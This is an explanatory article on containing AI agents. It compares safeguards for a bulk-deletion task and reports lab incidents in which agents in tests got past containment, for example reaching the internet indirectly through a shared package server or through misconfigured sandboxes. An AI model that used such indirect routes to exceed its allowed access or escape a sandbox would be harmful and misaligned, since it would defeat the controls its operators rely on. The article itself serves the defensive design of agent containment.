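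Being able to undo mistakes can make an agent better at its job as well as safer. *STRATUS* describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. If a repair makes things worse, the agents undo it and try another. Their success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, although they also differed from those agents in other ways.

### One agent under eight arrangements

Suppose a company has 100,000 customer records, including 8,000 for accounts marked as closed. At 10 p.m. it asks an agent to delete those 8,000, and nobody looks at the result until 8 a.m. The table shows the worst the agent could do under each arrangement. Each row after the first changes one part of the first arrangement.

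| Arrangement | Worst damage to the data | Could customer data leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the database, its backups and the internet | Every record and backup lost | Yes |
| Sandbox that protects only the agent's own computer | Every record and backup lost | Yes |
| Network list that permits only the database | Every record and backup lost | No |
| Credential that can read and delete only closed accounts | The 8,000 records the company wanted to delete | Yes, for those 8,000 |
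| Access only to a test copy with invented customers | A ruined test copy | No |
| Snapshot at 10 p.m., stored out of the agent's reach | All records deleted, then restored without the night's changes | Yes |
| 48-hour delay before any deletion becomes final | All records unavailable until staff restore them in the morning | Yes |
| Changes prepared in a copy, with a check that rejects more than 10,000 deletions or any change to backups | 10,000 active customers deleted, then restored from backup | Yes, unless the outbox also holds outgoing data |

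The sandbox in the second row makes no difference here because the valuable data is on another computer. The network list protects only against leaks, and the snapshot and the delay only against deletions. The check in the last row catches an agent that deletes everything, but not one that deletes the wrong 10,000 customers. Even if a company lowered its limit to 8,000, the agent could still delete 8,000 active customers.

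Combining the narrow credential, the network list and the snapshot limits the harm much more. The agent could then delete only closed accounts and leak nothing, and if somebody had marked an account as closed by mistake, staff could restore it. These restrictions barely hinder the agent because it doesn't need any of the access it loses.

A vaguer request would be harder to contain. If the company asked the agent to decide which customers were inactive, the agent would need permission to read all 100,000 records and delete any of them. The company would then have to rely on the network list, the snapshot and a good check. If the agent also had to email each customer whose account it closed, the snapshot could restore the accounts but not recall the emails, so the emails would have to wait in an outbox.

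### Shared services

Two environments are not separate if both can use the same third system. In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, the package server gave the agents an indirect route to the internet. OpenAI concluded that cutting direct connections is not enough if an agent can reach another system that has them. A diagram of the sandbox alone would not have shown the problem, because the weak point was outside it.

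TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists containment failures in tests of models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, all disclosed within about three weeks of OpenAI's own. One of Anthropic's three incidents had gone unnoticed for months. Several of the failures involved an unintended opening, such as a configuration error or an internet connection left available, so even a well-designed sandbox gives little protection if it is set up wrongly.

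OpenAI's redesign assumes that agents may break through any one part of the system:

- High-risk code runs inside virtual machines, which separate it from the computer underneath.
- Two independent sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one at the wider group of computers. Neither the agents nor the services they use should be able to change these controls.
- High-risk work gets no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content where a task needs it.
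- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

The layers help only if they fail independently. If an engineer copies a faulty list of addresses into both sets of network controls, the second set adds no protection against that fault. Gaps can also appear later, when several harmless-looking changes combine, so OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack the environment. It has published the design but no results showing how well the new layers work.

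Anthropic's experience suggests that newly written parts need the most testing. In the failures it describes, the standard sandboxes and virtual machines held, but software the company had written around them failed. Attackers have been trying to break the standard components for years, while a company's own proxy may never have been tested by a determined attacker.

### What containment costs

Blocking an agent's access also limits the work it can do. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation or install a package it needs, which is why OpenAI gave its agents the package server. OpenAI says its earlier controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. An agent could misuse any exception that makes it more useful. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can still leak what it can read, and that one with permission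 to change a project can still damage that project.

Isolation can also make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user had no agent. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside the machine and left only code execution inside, so the agent can now help diagnose the failure. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from customers' security software. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

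The amount of inconvenience worth accepting depends partly on the user. Claude Code can ask permission to go outside its sandbox because a programmer can often judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic gave Cowork a firmer boundary because most office workers can't make that judgment.

How to contain harm also depends on what could go wrong. If the main danger is deletion, a company can often pay for good backups instead of restricting the agent's access. Backups don't help against leaks, so to prevent those the company has to restrict what the agent can read or where it can send data. An agent that regularly reads confidential files should therefore be allowed to send data to far fewer addresses than one that works on public code.

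These choices get harder as companies give agents more access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and that this access makes its developers more productive. Better models make fewer mistakes, but each mistake can do more damage. If an agent became ten times less likely to make a serious mistake, but its new access made the average mistake 100 times as damaging, the expected damage would rise tenfold.
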